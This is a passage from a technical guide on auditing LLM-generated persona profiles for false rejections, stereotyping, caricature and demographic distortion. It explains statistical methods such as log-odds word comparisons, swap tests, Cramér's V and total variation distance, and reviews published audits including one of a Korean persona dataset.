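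### Measuring false rejections

The user can check for mistaken rejections, which the overall rejection rate does not measure, by running the screen on individual records from a census or survey. Since a real person gave each set of answers, the screen should pass nearly all of them. The user converts several hundred records into the same format as the profiles, runs them through the screen and examines every rejection. The sample should include extra records of people with uncommon combinations of traits, such as elderly students or male nurses, because a few hundred ordinary records may include hardly any.

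This test covers the fields but not the generated prose. To check rejections based on the prose, someone has to read a random sample of rejected profiles and decide which could describe a real person. Missed contradictions are easier to measure. The user adds known contradictions to sound profiles, including some between a field and the prose, and counts how many the screen finds.

The results should be broken down by kind of person, because an average can hide a high error rate in one group. In the worked example, the screen wrongly rejected 5% of sound profiles overall but 25% of those describing counter-stereotypical people. When the acceptance rates are known, weighting can partly correct for these errors. Counting each surviving counter-stereotypical profile as 1 ÷ 0.75 people and each of the others as 1 ÷ 0.97 restores the original counts of 80 and 800. However, no weight can restore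 a kind of person whom the screen always rejects.

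## Rejecting profiles that stereotype

A stereotyped profile usually describes somebody who could exist, so it passes a check for contradictions. It is also hard to recognise on its own. One Black nurse who calls herself resilient is unremarkable, but something is wrong if most of the Black nurses in a pool describe themselves that way and hardly any of the White nurses do. Most tests for stereotyping therefore compare groups of profiles, and whoever runs them still has to decide which individual profiles to reject.

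The tests also have to catch stereotypes that aren't insulting. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of how people perceive AI companions with racial identities, argues that reducing a group to its culturally salient traits is harmful even when none of the traits is derogatory.

### Comparing word counts

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) describes a test that needs no ready-made list of stereotypes. It finds words that a model uses more often for one group than for an unmarked group, one that people treat as the default and rarely name. For American English, the paper takes White people and men as the unmarked groups. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 2,700 short self-descriptions covering 15 groups, from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."

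The test compares the odds of a word in two sets of texts. Suppose the word occurs a times among the A words written about a group, and b times among the B words written about the unmarked group. The log-odds ratio is

δ = ln[(a + α) ÷ (A + α₀ − a − α)] − ln[(b + α) ÷ (B + α₀ − b − α)].

The terms α and α₀ are the prior, which acts like extra text added to both sides. It has α₀ words in all, and the word in question makes up α of them. Cheng and colleagues base the prior on the other profiles in their collection. The uncertainty in δ is roughly

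standard error = √[1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)],

and z is δ divided by the standard error. The formulas come from *Fightin' Words*, a 2008 method by Monroe and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues select words with a z above 1.96, which chance alone would produce for about one word in 40.

Suppose "resilience" occurs 120 times in 20,000 words about Black people and 30 times in 20,000 words about White people. Without a prior, δ is ln(120 ÷ 19,880) − ln(30 ÷ 19,970), or 1.39, so the odds of the word are about four times as high in the profiles of Black people. The standard error is √(1/120 + 1/30), or 0.20, and z is about 6.8.

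The prior matters most for rare words. If a word occurs three times for one group and never for the other, the formula without a prior requires the logarithm of zero. With a prior of 20,000 words from other profiles, including this word twice, δ is 0.92 and z is only 1.1, so the test doesn't select the word.

When a group is defined by both race and gender, a word must pass a comparison on each. For example, a word counts as distinctive of Black women only if it is significantly more common in their profiles than in both those of White people and those of men.

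A high z can still be misleading, because the formula treats every occurrence as separate evidence. A model that calls someone resilient in its first sentence tends to return to the theme. If a word appears k times in every profile that contains it, the true standard error is about √k times the one the formula gives. With three uses per profile, the z of 6.8 falls to 3.9, and with ten uses it falls to 2.2. Counting each word only once per profile avoids the problem. Testing many words also causes false alarms. In a vocabulary of 2,000 words, about 50 could exceed 1.96 by chance, so a threshold of about 4 is safer.

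The 2023 results come from models that few people still use, but Lutz and colleagues applied the same method to newer ones in 2025. The table shows some of the words each study found for four groups of women.

| Group | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (2023) | Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | petite, almondshaped, delicate, silky | petite, almondshaped, delicate, heritage |
| Black | strength, resilience, crown, grace | strength, resilience, ancestors, justice |
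| Hispanic | vibrant, curves, rhythm, beautiful | vibrant, warm, proud, heritage |
| Middle Eastern | hijab, modest, headscarf, flowing | faith, traditions, warmth, independent |

The two studies used different prompts, so the exact lists are not comparable, but the overlap is striking for models from four different developers.

Somebody has to read the words, because not all of them reflect stereotypes. "Blue" is distinctive of White profiles in the 2023 study, presumably because of eye colour. The test also misses clichés that a model applies equally to every group, and ideas that the model expresses in different words each time. Because White profiles serve as the standard, the test misses clichés about White people unless someone reverses the comparison. Lutz and colleagues reversed it and found "yoga" for White women and "beer" for White men.

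A comparison with White profiles also can't show whether the model exaggerates a real difference, a weakness noted earlier in Lutz and colleagues' word counts. That requires a comparison with texts by real people. *A Tale of Two Identities* uses such texts as its second point of reference, according to *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), a paper on how researchers define the harm of leaving groups out or flattening them.

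### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) tests whether a simulated person's group crowds out everything else about them. GPT-4 wrote forum comments and interview answers as members of various groups. When the topic was computers and electronics, comments by "a person" were about computers, while those by "a nonbinary person" were about identity and activism.

The test uses about 100 texts of each of these kinds:

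- the group on the topic, such as a non-binary person on computers
- an unspecified person on the same topic
- the group with no topic at all

The first measurement is individuation, or how easily a program can tell the group's comments about computers from an unspecified person's. Another model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples, trains on 80% of the embeddings and then sorts the rest. If its accuracy is 50%, which is no better than guessing, the texts cannot be caricatures. High accuracy is not necessarily a fault, since real groups also differ in their views on many topics. In the interviews, the classifier scored above 95% for every group, so individuation was little help in telling good simulations from bad ones.

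The second measurement, exaggeration, shows whether the texts are more about the group than about the topic. It takes four steps.

1. The word comparison from *Marked Personas* finds the words that distinguish the group's texts without a topic from an unspecified person's texts on the topic.
2. Averaging the embeddings of the sentences that contain these words gives one point for the group and one for the topic.
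3. Subtracting the topic's point from the group's gives a direction.
4. For each text, a program calculates the cosine similarity between its embedding and this direction, which runs from −1 (entirely towards the topic) to 1 (entirely towards the group).

If c is the average similarity for one kind of text, then

exaggeration = [c(group, topic) − c(person, topic)] ÷ [c(group, no topic) − c(person, topic)].

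A score of 0 means that the group's comments are as much about the topic as an unspecified person's, and a score of 1 means that they are as much about the group as comments written without a topic. Suppose the average is −0.20 for an unspecified person on computers, 0.30 for a non-binary person without a topic, and 0.10 for a non-binary person on computers. The exaggeration score is then (0.10 + 0.20) ÷ (0.30 + 0.20), or 0.6.

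In the forum comments, GPT-4 exaggerated most for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people. In the interviews, the five worst groups were the same except that 80-year-olds replaced Black people. The worst topics were broad and uncontroversial, led by health, philosophy and religion, and education. Narrower topics produced less caricature, including when Cheng and colleagues tested health topics at five levels of detail. A prompt for a profile can therefore ask what the person does on a Tuesday morning instead of asking for a description.

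These scores describe GPT-4 in 2023. Lutz and colleagues used a different test on newer models and also got their worst results for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people. This suggests that those groups deserve the closest attention with any model.

A text with a low score can still contain stereotypes. The texts GPT-4 wrote as "a woman" had some of the lowest exaggeration scores, yet Cheng and colleagues found several gender stereotypes in them. In one, written without a set topic, the woman described how satisfied she was with her new vacuum cleaner. The test measures how far the group displaces the topic, so it can miss a stereotype that fits the topic, such as when a woman answers a question about household spending by discussing detergent.

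A full profile covers many topics, so the natural way to test it is to split it into parts, such as work, money and leisure, and score each part against the same part of profiles with no group label. Cheng and colleagues suggest splitting long texts similarly. Each text also has its own similarity score, so a user can rank a group's profiles and read the most extreme first.

### The swap test

Profiles in a pool differ in many ways. If the Hispanic profiles mention cooking more often than the White ones, the reason might be that more of them describe cooks. The swap test rules out such explanations. The user changes only the group label in a profile, generates the prose again, and looks for anything else that changed.

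Lutz and colleagues in effect ran a large swap test, because they used the same prompts for all 15 groups. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic people were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group. The label was the only part of the prompts that could explain this difference.

One new version per label is not enough, since the prose changes whenever the model runs again. Suppose a user generates 50 descriptions of the same nurse from Ohio as a White woman and 50 as a Hispanic woman. A grandmother's cooking appears in 2 of the White versions and 22 of the Hispanic ones. The difference between the shares is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of

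√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 50 + 0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 50),

or about 7.5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A useful control is to generate another 50 White versions and compare them with the first 50. If a trait varies as much between those two sets as between the groups, the label is not responsible.

Another way to do the test is to have the model edit a finished profile. *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to create sets of fictional web users who differ mainly in one attribute, so that people can see which advertisements each one receives. The prompt tells the model to change only the chosen attribute and make only the modifications this requires. Changes are easy to see because most of the wording stays the same. They also show which other details the model alters even when told to make only necessary edits. If it replaces a woman's chess club with a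 dance class when her ethnicity is changed to Hispanic, the stereotype is obvious.

Some attributes cannot change alone. When Chen and colleagues vary a person's income, the model may also adjust her job title, because a director is unlikely to earn a cleaner's wage. The user should therefore list the details that may change with the label before running the test. If the label is sex, the list would include the name and pronouns but not the occupation.

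The swap test misses stereotypes tied to fields it doesn't change. If the 71-year-old Ruth can't use her phone whether she is described as White or Black, only changing her age would reveal the stereotype. The test also can't show whether a difference is accurate. More Hispanic than White Americans speak Spanish, so a pool of profiles in which both groups spoke it equally often would be wrong. Determining how large the difference should be requires reference data.

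### Programs that flag stereotyped sentences

Reading every profile in a large pool takes too long, so some developers train a classifier to screen them. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added one to Persona-L, a program that lets designers generate profiles of people with Down syndrome and chat with the profiles.

Existing collections of stereotyped sentences covered gender and occupation but not Down syndrome. Wu and colleagues therefore collected 30 sentences about family, education and work, had three people label them as stereotyped or neutral, and used GPT-4 to write 500 more. They trained several small language models on the combined data and had the best three vote on each sentence. Persona-L highlights any sentence they flag and shows a confidence score with a short explanation, but doesn't delete the sentence.

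The classifier labeled 82% of the test sentences correctly. It did best on Down syndrome stereotypes, with an F1 score of 99% (a measure that combines the share of stereotypes found with the share of flags that are correct). In Persona-L, however, it flagged some sentences that seemed neutral, and Wu and colleagues call its performance there suboptimal. One likely reason is that GPT-4 wrote most of the Down syndrome examples for both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned their style. The test also included only 34 Down syndrome examples.

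Even without this problem, an accuracy of 82% is too low for automatic rejection. If 50 of every 1,000 sentences are stereotyped and the classifier labels 82% of each kind correctly, it will flag 41 stereotyped sentences and 171 neutral ones, so about four out of five flags will be mistakes. A reader can use the flags to find sentences to check, but rejecting every flagged profile would discard many good ones.

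Wu and colleagues then interviewed ten people who care for or work with people with Down syndrome, including parents, siblings, teachers and a speech pathologist. The participants created profiles, talked to one of them, and marked any stereotyped statements themselves before seeing the program's flags. They found that the program had missed some cases and was too sensitive in others.

The simulated people's constant cheerfulness bothered participants most. One complained that "everything has an exclamation point", and others missed any sign of frustration or struggle. Each cheerful sentence is harmless on its own, so a program that checks one sentence at a time will pass a profile made up entirely of them. Participants also objected that the form for choosing a person's attributes offered no age above 40. The limit existed because the underlying accounts covered only people aged 10 to 40,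 but several participants took it to imply that people with Down syndrome die young.

### Whether models notice their own assumptions

A simpler idea is to ask the model that wrote a profile which details it based on a stereotype. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested how well models can do this. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people, such as a job and two hobbies. The models then completed six tasks for each person, including choosing a birthday gift and describing their apartment.

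Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four classes. A claim was grounded if it restated a fact, reasonable if it followed from a fact in one common-sense step, a stereotype if it relied on the person's group or occupation, and fabricated if it had no basis. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with a human annotator on 90% of a sample of 400 claims. On average, 10.5% of a model's claims were stereotypes and 31.1% were fabricated.

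Each model also sorted its own claims. The table shows the percentage of these claims that five of the models and the judge classed as stereotyped or fabricated.

| Model | Model's own estimate | Judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 35.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2 | 43.1 |

Models that reported making fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them. The rank correlation across all 12 models was −0.60, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.90 to slightly above zero. Either way, someone choosing a model for a project should not rely on the model's own reports of how many unsupported claims it makes.

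A model's self-assessment is more useful for comparing its own texts. Sun and colleagues calculated how often a model gave the higher estimate to whichever of two texts the judge rated worse. Guessing would do this 50% of the time, and the models did it between 58% and 83% of the time. Self-assessment can therefore help decide which profiles a person should read first.

A profile of a fictional person is supposed to contain invented details, unlike an assistant's description of its user. If the fields don't mention a pet, the model can still give the person a cat, and details like this make the profile less of a caricature. A judge that screens profiles should therefore count only the stereotypes. It should see the fields and, for each detail the model added, name the field that suggested it, if any. For example, if the model gave a software engineer a minimalist apartment because of his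 job, the judge should count the apartment but not his cat.

Stereotypes made up 19.8% of the claims about apartments but only 8.8% of those about gifts, since a model can choose a gift based on a stated hobby but has to guess what a home looks like. Giving the model a few facts about the home, drawn at random or from survey data, should reduce stereotyping.

A separate judge is better than self-assessment, but it may still share the writing model's stereotypes. Agreement with one annotator shows only that the judge's verdicts match that person's reading of the claims. Before using a judge to screen profiles, the user should have members of the groups described label a sample, then compare the judge's verdicts with their labels.

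### Who should rate the profiles

People who know little about a group are poor judges of whether a profile stereotypes it. *CoMPosT* cites psychological research showing that people are more likely to believe stereotypes about groups they have less experience with. *Marked Personas* draws on a study by Kambhatla and colleagues, in which Black and White Americans described themselves and imagined being of the other race. The descriptions of imagined Black people contained the most stereotypes. Someone who would write such a description may well find a similar generated one believable.

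People who rate profiles of a group should therefore belong to that group and come from the place the profiles describe. For *SAFARI* (2026), a collection of stereotypes from sub-Saharan Africa, interviewers asked people which stereotypes they knew from their own society. They also recorded each respondent's tribe and, where relevant, sub-tribe, and asked them to rate each stereotype's offensiveness from 1 to 5. An American rater would probably not recognise a stereotype about a Kenyan or Nigerian sub-tribe.

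Relatives and professionals can help when members of a group can't easily take part, but their knowledge has limits too. One of Wu and colleagues' participants said teamwork was never a strength of the children with Down syndrome she had worked with. Another thought only very high-functioning people could do certain customer service jobs. These remarks come from experience, but a screen that used them as rules would remove every profile of someone who does such a job. Relatives' views should only supplement those of people with Down syndrome.

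Raters also need a separate question about stereotyping. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants compared ten generated profiles with ten written by people with little experience of writing profiles. They found the generated ones clearer, more consistent and more informative, but also significantly more stereotypical. A single score for quality could have favoured the stereotyped profiles. Asking raters which detail is the problem also helps, because in the study of addiction profiles, some experts gave high stereotype scores for a different fault.

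The number of raters needed depends on how much they disagree. If individual scores on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of three raters has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √3, or about 0.9 points. Nine raters reduce this to 0.5. Since rating every profile nine times is rarely practical, three members of the group can rate each profile in the sample, and more can rate those whose averages fall close to the threshold.

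Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement matters when rejections are rare. Suppose two raters each reject 10% of profiles and agree on 90% of all profiles. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is only 0.44. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for two design experts who rated the study's profiles and found little stereotyping. This high agreement is encouraging, but two people from the same profession can miss the same stereotypes. Chen and colleagues chose the experts for their experience with user design, not because they belonged to the groups in the profiles.

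Averaging everyone's scores can hide the view of group members. If five outsiders give a profile 2 out of 7 for stereotyping and two members give it 6, the average is 3.1, and the profile would pass a rejection threshold of 4. Separate averages for members and outsiders avoid this problem. If only members object, their view should normally decide. If only outsiders object, someone should ask members before rejecting the profile, because an outsider may be wary of any profile of a Black woman who sings gospel, including a lifelike one.

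Members of a group will also disagree about a profile, and no formula can resolve their disagreements. The reasons they give are more useful than their average rating. If older members find the person in a profile recognisable and younger ones don't, the profile may simply describe someone older. If several members independently object to the same phrase, rewriting it will usually solve the problem.

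### From scores to a rejection rule

The word comparison and the swap test give results for groups, so they do not directly identify faulty profiles. In the earlier invented example, 10% of Hispanic Americans would mention their grandmother's cooking, but 40% of the generated Hispanic profiles do. A single profile that mentions it describes an ordinary person, and rejecting every such profile would reduce the share to zero when it should be 10%.

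If a share p of the profiles has a trait and the right share is q, the proportion of those profiles to keep is

q(1 − p) ÷ [p(1 − q)].

Out of 1,000 profiles, the user keeps all 600 without the trait and about one in six of the 400 with it. That leaves 667 profiles, of which 67, or 10%, have the trait. The user should choose those 67 at random, so that the cut doesn't also change the mix of ages or jobs. Rewriting wastes less because it keeps all 1,000 profiles. If the model rewrites 300 of the 400 with a different topic and leaves their fields unchanged, the share with the trait also falls to 10%.

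With a caricature, the fault is in the profile itself. A workable rule is to reject or rewrite a profile if it gives the group as the only reason for a trait, as in "like everyone her age", or if too many of its details come from the group label. For the second test, a judge or rater counts the details that aren't in the fields and calculates the share that come from the label. One of GPT-4o's profiles of Black people in *A Tale of Two Identities*, which mentions resilience, gospel music, social justice and natural hair care, would score close to 100%.

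The user should set the threshold using self-descriptions from real members of the group, scored in the same way as the profiles, so that no more than, say, 5% of them fail. Some real people do write mostly about their heritage, and a threshold chosen without such texts might exclude them all. Each group needs its own threshold, because a shared one could reject 2% of real self-descriptions by White people and 20% of those by Hispanic people. Each threshold also needs to be based on a fair number of texts, because if 5 out of 100 fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

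The comparison is fair only if the real people received the same request as the model. People who have just read a question about ethnicity will write more about ethnicity than people asked to describe an average day.

### Why banning words does not work

A list of forbidden words is the easiest rule to write, but a model can express the same stereotype in other words. If a user bans "resilience", the model can write that a woman never gives up, or that she has overcome every obstacle. In the earlier table, the newer models' top words for Middle Eastern women no longer included "hijab" and "headscarf", but they did include "faith" and "traditions". The prompts and models differed, so this isn't the effect of a ban, but a filter based on the 2023 list would have missed much the same stereotype in the newer profiles.

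A ban on listed words also rejects profiles that don't stereotype. "Strength" is on the list for Black women, and a rule against it would reject the profile of a physiotherapist who teaches strength training.

Asking for the opposite of the stereotype can create a new one. Cheng and colleagues found that "independent" was a distinctive word only in GPT-3.5's profiles of women, and "leader" and "powerful" only in those of Black people. Mentioning independence only for women implies that it is surprising in a woman. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias caused this pattern.

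Searching for the theme works better. A judge can answer the same question about every profile, such as whether it presents the person mainly as someone who has overcome hardship, and the user can then compare the share of yes answers across groups. After the model rewrites the affected profiles, the user should run the word comparison again, because the top of the new list will show which words have replaced the old ones.

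## Checking the pool as a whole and choosing the final set

When Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote 10,000 profiles of American housekeepers, 99.9% were Hispanic. Each profile could pass the checks described so far, because the fault shows only in the pool as a whole, as with the all-female nurses in the first section.

The figure comes from *Generating the Modal Worker*, in which van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audited profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium each received the same short prompt, which named an occupation and asked for a profile of someone in the United States. The researchers sent every request separately and did not ask for any particular balance of people. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model, but only 1,000 from DeepSeek, and compared them with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.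 (The paper gives the total as more than 1.5 million, although these numbers add up to about 1.27 million.)

On average, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low and the share of Black workers 9 points too low. The share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high and that of Asian workers 12 points too high. The shortfall of Black workers is more serious because they make up a much smaller part of the workforce, and in many occupations they almost disappeared.

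Part of the White shortfall arises because the Bureau records Hispanic ethnicity separately from race. A White Hispanic cook therefore appears in both groups, while the models gave over 99% of their people a single label. The four average shifts add up to −11 points, so double counting may explain about 11 of the 31 points, which leaves most of the shortfall unexplained.

### One kind of person per occupation

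The models also tended to repeat the same kind of person within an occupation. The table shows the shares of the most common gender and the most common race in the median occupation.

| Model | Most common gender | Most common race |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |

To separate general shifts from exaggeration, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve for each group that relates its share of the profiles to its real share across the occupations. If the curve is too steep, the models widen differences that already exist. The curves were too steep for Asian, White and Hispanic workers, and slightly too steep for women. Asian workers were only 3.4 points too common in a typical occupation, but the share of Mistral's biologists who were Asian was 87 points too high. The models left Black workers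 out of most occupations and included them mainly in a few, such as GPT-4's security guards and bus drivers, so although the curve for Black workers was too flat, it doesn't show less stereotyping.

The repeated person did not always fit the stereotype. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the profiles reversed the real majority gender, usually by making a male-dominated occupation mostly female. Women are 23% of American chefs but were the majority in all four models' profiles, and they were 78% of Gemini's engineers, compared with a real share of 15%. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to increase diversity overcorrected. Reversing the majority does not make a pool more varied if nearly everyone in it is still the same gender.

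### Checking one attribute at a time

The easiest check of a pool compares each attribute's marginal distribution with reference data. Researchers choose how close the two must be, and some published limits are loose. Selvam and Ghosh aimed to keep the largest error in any category of an attribute within 10 percentage points, and the average of these largest errors within 7 points per country. Under the first limit, a group that makes up 12% of the population could make up only 2% of the pool. They state that passing this check does not validate the joint distributions.

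A pool can also match the census closely but misrepresent the population on the attribute that matters most to the study. For *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026) built 537 American and Canadian profiles whose age, gender and education matched national figures almost exactly. They based political orientation on assumptions about who is active online, and 54% of the American profiles leaned left while 32% leaned right. One of the simulated events was the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights, and politics surely affects reactions to that event more than education does. When the census doesn't cover an attribute like this, a survey can supply the reference data.

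### Checking links between attributes

Joint distributions come next. Cramér's V measures how strongly two attributes are linked, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one attribute fully determines the other). The formula is

V = √[χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1))],

where n is the number of people and k is the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. To get χ², take each cell's actual count minus the count expected if the attributes were unrelated, square the difference, divide by the expected count, and add up the results.

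Suppose the reference data cover 500 men and 500 women, and 90 men and 10 women work in a certain occupation. If sex made no difference, there would be 50 of each. The four cells then give

χ² = 40²/50 + 40²/50 + 40²/450 + 40²/450 = 71.1,

and V is √(71.1 ÷ 1,000), or 0.27. If the pool has 70 men and 30 women in the occupation, V is 0.13. Dividing the pool's V by the reference V gives a ratio of 0.5, so the pool has kept half the strength of the real link.

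An auditor can flag any pair of attributes whose ratio falls below a threshold such as 0.7. The table shows how five pools would do on this check.

| Men and women in the occupation | V | Ratio | Below 0.7? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 70 and 30 | 0.13 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 80 and 20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | No |
| 100 and 0 | 0.33 | 1.25 | No |
| 10 and 90 | 0.27 | 1.00 | No |

The last two pools pass although one has no women in the occupation and the other has the sexes reversed. V measures only the strength of a link, so it cannot detect a reversal. A low-ratio flag is designed to find weakened links, so it misses exaggerated ones, and most of the stereotyped pools in the 41-occupation audit would pass it. An auditor also needs to set an upper limit on the ratio and compare the actual shares in each cell.

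Small pools cause a different problem, because chance alone makes unrelated traits look somewhat linked. If sex and occupation were unrelated, with two sexes and ten occupations, V would typically be about 0.3 in a pool of 100 profiles and 0.1 in a pool of 1,000. A corrected version of V subtracts the part expected by chance.

The same pool can exaggerate the link between gender and occupation and lose the link between gender and pay. In the Bureau's figures that van der Linden and colleagues used, men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the same occupation. In the profiles from three of the four models, the median gap was zero. Someone who used these profiles to study pay would find occupations strictly divided by gender but equal pay within them.

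### The audit of Nemotron-Personas-Korea

The joint distributions can also be wrong when a program draws the attributes from official statistics. In April 2026, NVIDIA released a million profiles of Korean adults, built from linked probability tables as described earlier. According to its documentation, the method assumes that sex, income, education and field of study each influence occupation without interactions. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, tested how this assumption affected the pool.

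The marginal distributions of age, sex and province were very accurate, with province shares off by an average of 0.06 percentage points. Education was less accurate: the share of people with a bachelor's degree was 7.1 points too high. Bae then compared six joint distributions with Korean reference data, using the 0.7 threshold. The last two in the table are controls, which Bae expected to pass.

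| Attributes | V in the pool | V in the reference | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 |
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 |
| Sex, age and active military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 |
| Sex, age and taking part in the labour force | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 |
| Birth year, sex and first name (control) | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 |
| Sex and marital status (control) | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 |

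In the pool, women make up 29% of plant and machine operators, compared with 10% in Korea, and 40% of managers, compared with 19%. They make up only 41% of clerical workers, compared with 53%. Sex still has some influence on occupation in the pool, so the draws were not fully independent, but women's share varies much less between these occupations than it does in Korea.

The link between studies and work is weaker still. Among real education graduates, 83% work in professional jobs, compared with only 40% of those in the pool. For engineering graduates, the figures are 53% and 30%. The reference survey covers recent graduates, while the pool includes graduates of all ages, so Bae repeated one comparison using only profiles aged 23 to 26. The share of engineering graduates working as plant and machine operators was still about 14 percentage points too low.

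Military service is the clearest failure. Most Korean men have to serve, and between 26% and 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty at any time. In the pool, only 1.1% of men aged 19 to 25 are on active duty, and the share rises to 1.7% among those aged 31 to 35. Each profile is believable on its own, because a man of 21 may have finished his service or not yet begun, but the pool has too few young conscripts to represent Korea.

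The controls show that the audit doesn't reject every joint distribution. In the pool, as in Korea, first names typical of older generations are rarer among younger people, and the shares by sex and marital status are within 3 percentage points of the official figures. NVIDIA may have drawn these attributes from the same statistics, so the controls test the audit more than the pool.

The failing ratio of 0.58 for sex and occupation is uncertain because it depends on how jobs are classified. The profiles describe occupations in free text, so Bae had to sort 2,120 job labels into official classes. A program using simple rules produced the 0.58. After Bae reviewed 757 of the labels by hand, the ratio rose to between 0.71 and 0.73, which passes the threshold of 0.7. One disputed case, whether security guards are service workers or unskilled workers, affects 28,754 profiles. Since the threshold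 is a rule of thumb, the share of women in each class is better evidence. Women made up 29% of plant and machine operators with either method.

Bae found similar errors in the American collection, where women make up about half of construction labourers instead of 4%. The French collection had no occupation group outside the accepted range, but the comparison used only six broad groups. When Bae merged the Korean occupations into six groups, the number of groups outside the range fell from four of nine to two of six, so these counts cannot be used to rank the countries' collections.

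### What the figures cannot distinguish

A pool with too many female plant operators might result from a deliberate effort against stereotypes, or from a program that ignored the link between sex and occupation. Bae points out that the figures look the same in both cases. NVIDIA could have intended the more even mix, the language model could have shifted the profiles towards it, or the software's default settings could have caused it. Only the company's own records, such as the list of attributes that each draw depended on, could show which explanation is correct.

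An estimate of how many women work in factories will be wrong whatever the reason, but the reason matters when deciding whether to correct the pool. An even mix is useful for testing whether hiring software treats women and men differently, so nobody should correct it in that case. Whoever commissions a pool should therefore write down beforehand which links it should reproduce and which it should weaken.

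The labour force figures are another example of a good ratio hiding errors. The ratio is almost perfect at 1.09, but the share of men in their twenties in the labour force is 16 percentage points too high, and the shares of men and women over 60 are about 13 points too low.

### The choice of reference data

A pool's distance from reality also depends on which official figures represent reality. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared the same Korean collection with several official sources. They combined sex, six age groups and 17 provinces into 204 cells and calculated the total variation distance,

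distance = ½ × Σ |share in the pool − share in the reference|,

summed over all the cells. The result is the largest possible error in the size of any group defined by those three attributes.

| Reference data | Distance (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Resident register, April 2026 | 1.81 |
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.75 |
| 2024 census, Korean nationals only | 0.56 |
| 2024 census, including foreign residents | 1.42 |
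| 2025 census, Korean nationals only | 1.39 |

These distances are all small. A pool that matched the three marginal distributions but had no links between the variables would be 5.2 points from the April 2026 register, and a perfect random draw of a million people would be about 0.5 points away. But the choice of reference can triple the distance. The register changed by 1.6 points between January 2025 and April 2026, as the population aged and people moved.

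The choice of register also changes which group seems to be the problem. The pool has 1.1 percentage points too few people aged 70 and over compared with the April 2026 register, but the gap almost vanishes with the January 2025 register. The pool was therefore probably accurate for an earlier date, but an auditor who used only the 2026 register might conclude that the generator handles old people badly.

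The reference should describe the people the pool has to represent when the pool is used. For a Korean election poll, that means the register of residents, while a study of housing demand might need to include foreign residents. Auditors should choose the reference before calculating any distances, because trying several and reporting the closest makes the pool look better than it is.

### Variety within each group

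A pool with the right number of people in every group can still describe the members of each group too similarly. For structured attributes, Shannon entropy measures this variety:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the share of each category. An occupation divided evenly between two genders scores 1, one divided 90 to 10 scores 0.47, and one with a single gender scores 0. In the 41-occupation audit, the real workforce averaged 0.66 for gender, compared with 0.15 for Mistral and 0.45 for Gemini.

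Entropy measures how varied the pool is, but not which groups are over- or underrepresented. Gemini's average entropy for race was 1.26, very close to the real 1.32, yet its share of White workers in a typical occupation was 44 percentage points too low. The entropy check can therefore supplement the comparison of shares but cannot replace it.

Variety in the prose is harder to measure, and some popular measures don't capture differences between profiles. In *When AI Writes Personas*, Sethi, Salminen and colleagues (2025) analysed 600 descriptions from five models and found a rich vocabulary whatever the person's age, gender or country. Their measures include the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. A high ratio means that a description seldom repeats words, but a thousand copies of that description would each get the same high ratio.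 Checking whether people in a group resemble one another requires comparing different profiles, ideally alongside texts by real members of the group, as the earlier comparison with 126 American adults did.

### Near-duplicates

Some profiles are so similar to others that they add nothing to the pool. One way to find them is to break each text into short sequences of words or letters, then divide the number of sequences two texts share by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts combined. Another is to compare embeddings, which also catches profiles that give the same facts in different words. Both methods need shortcuts for large pools, because 40 million profiles form about 800 trillion pairs.

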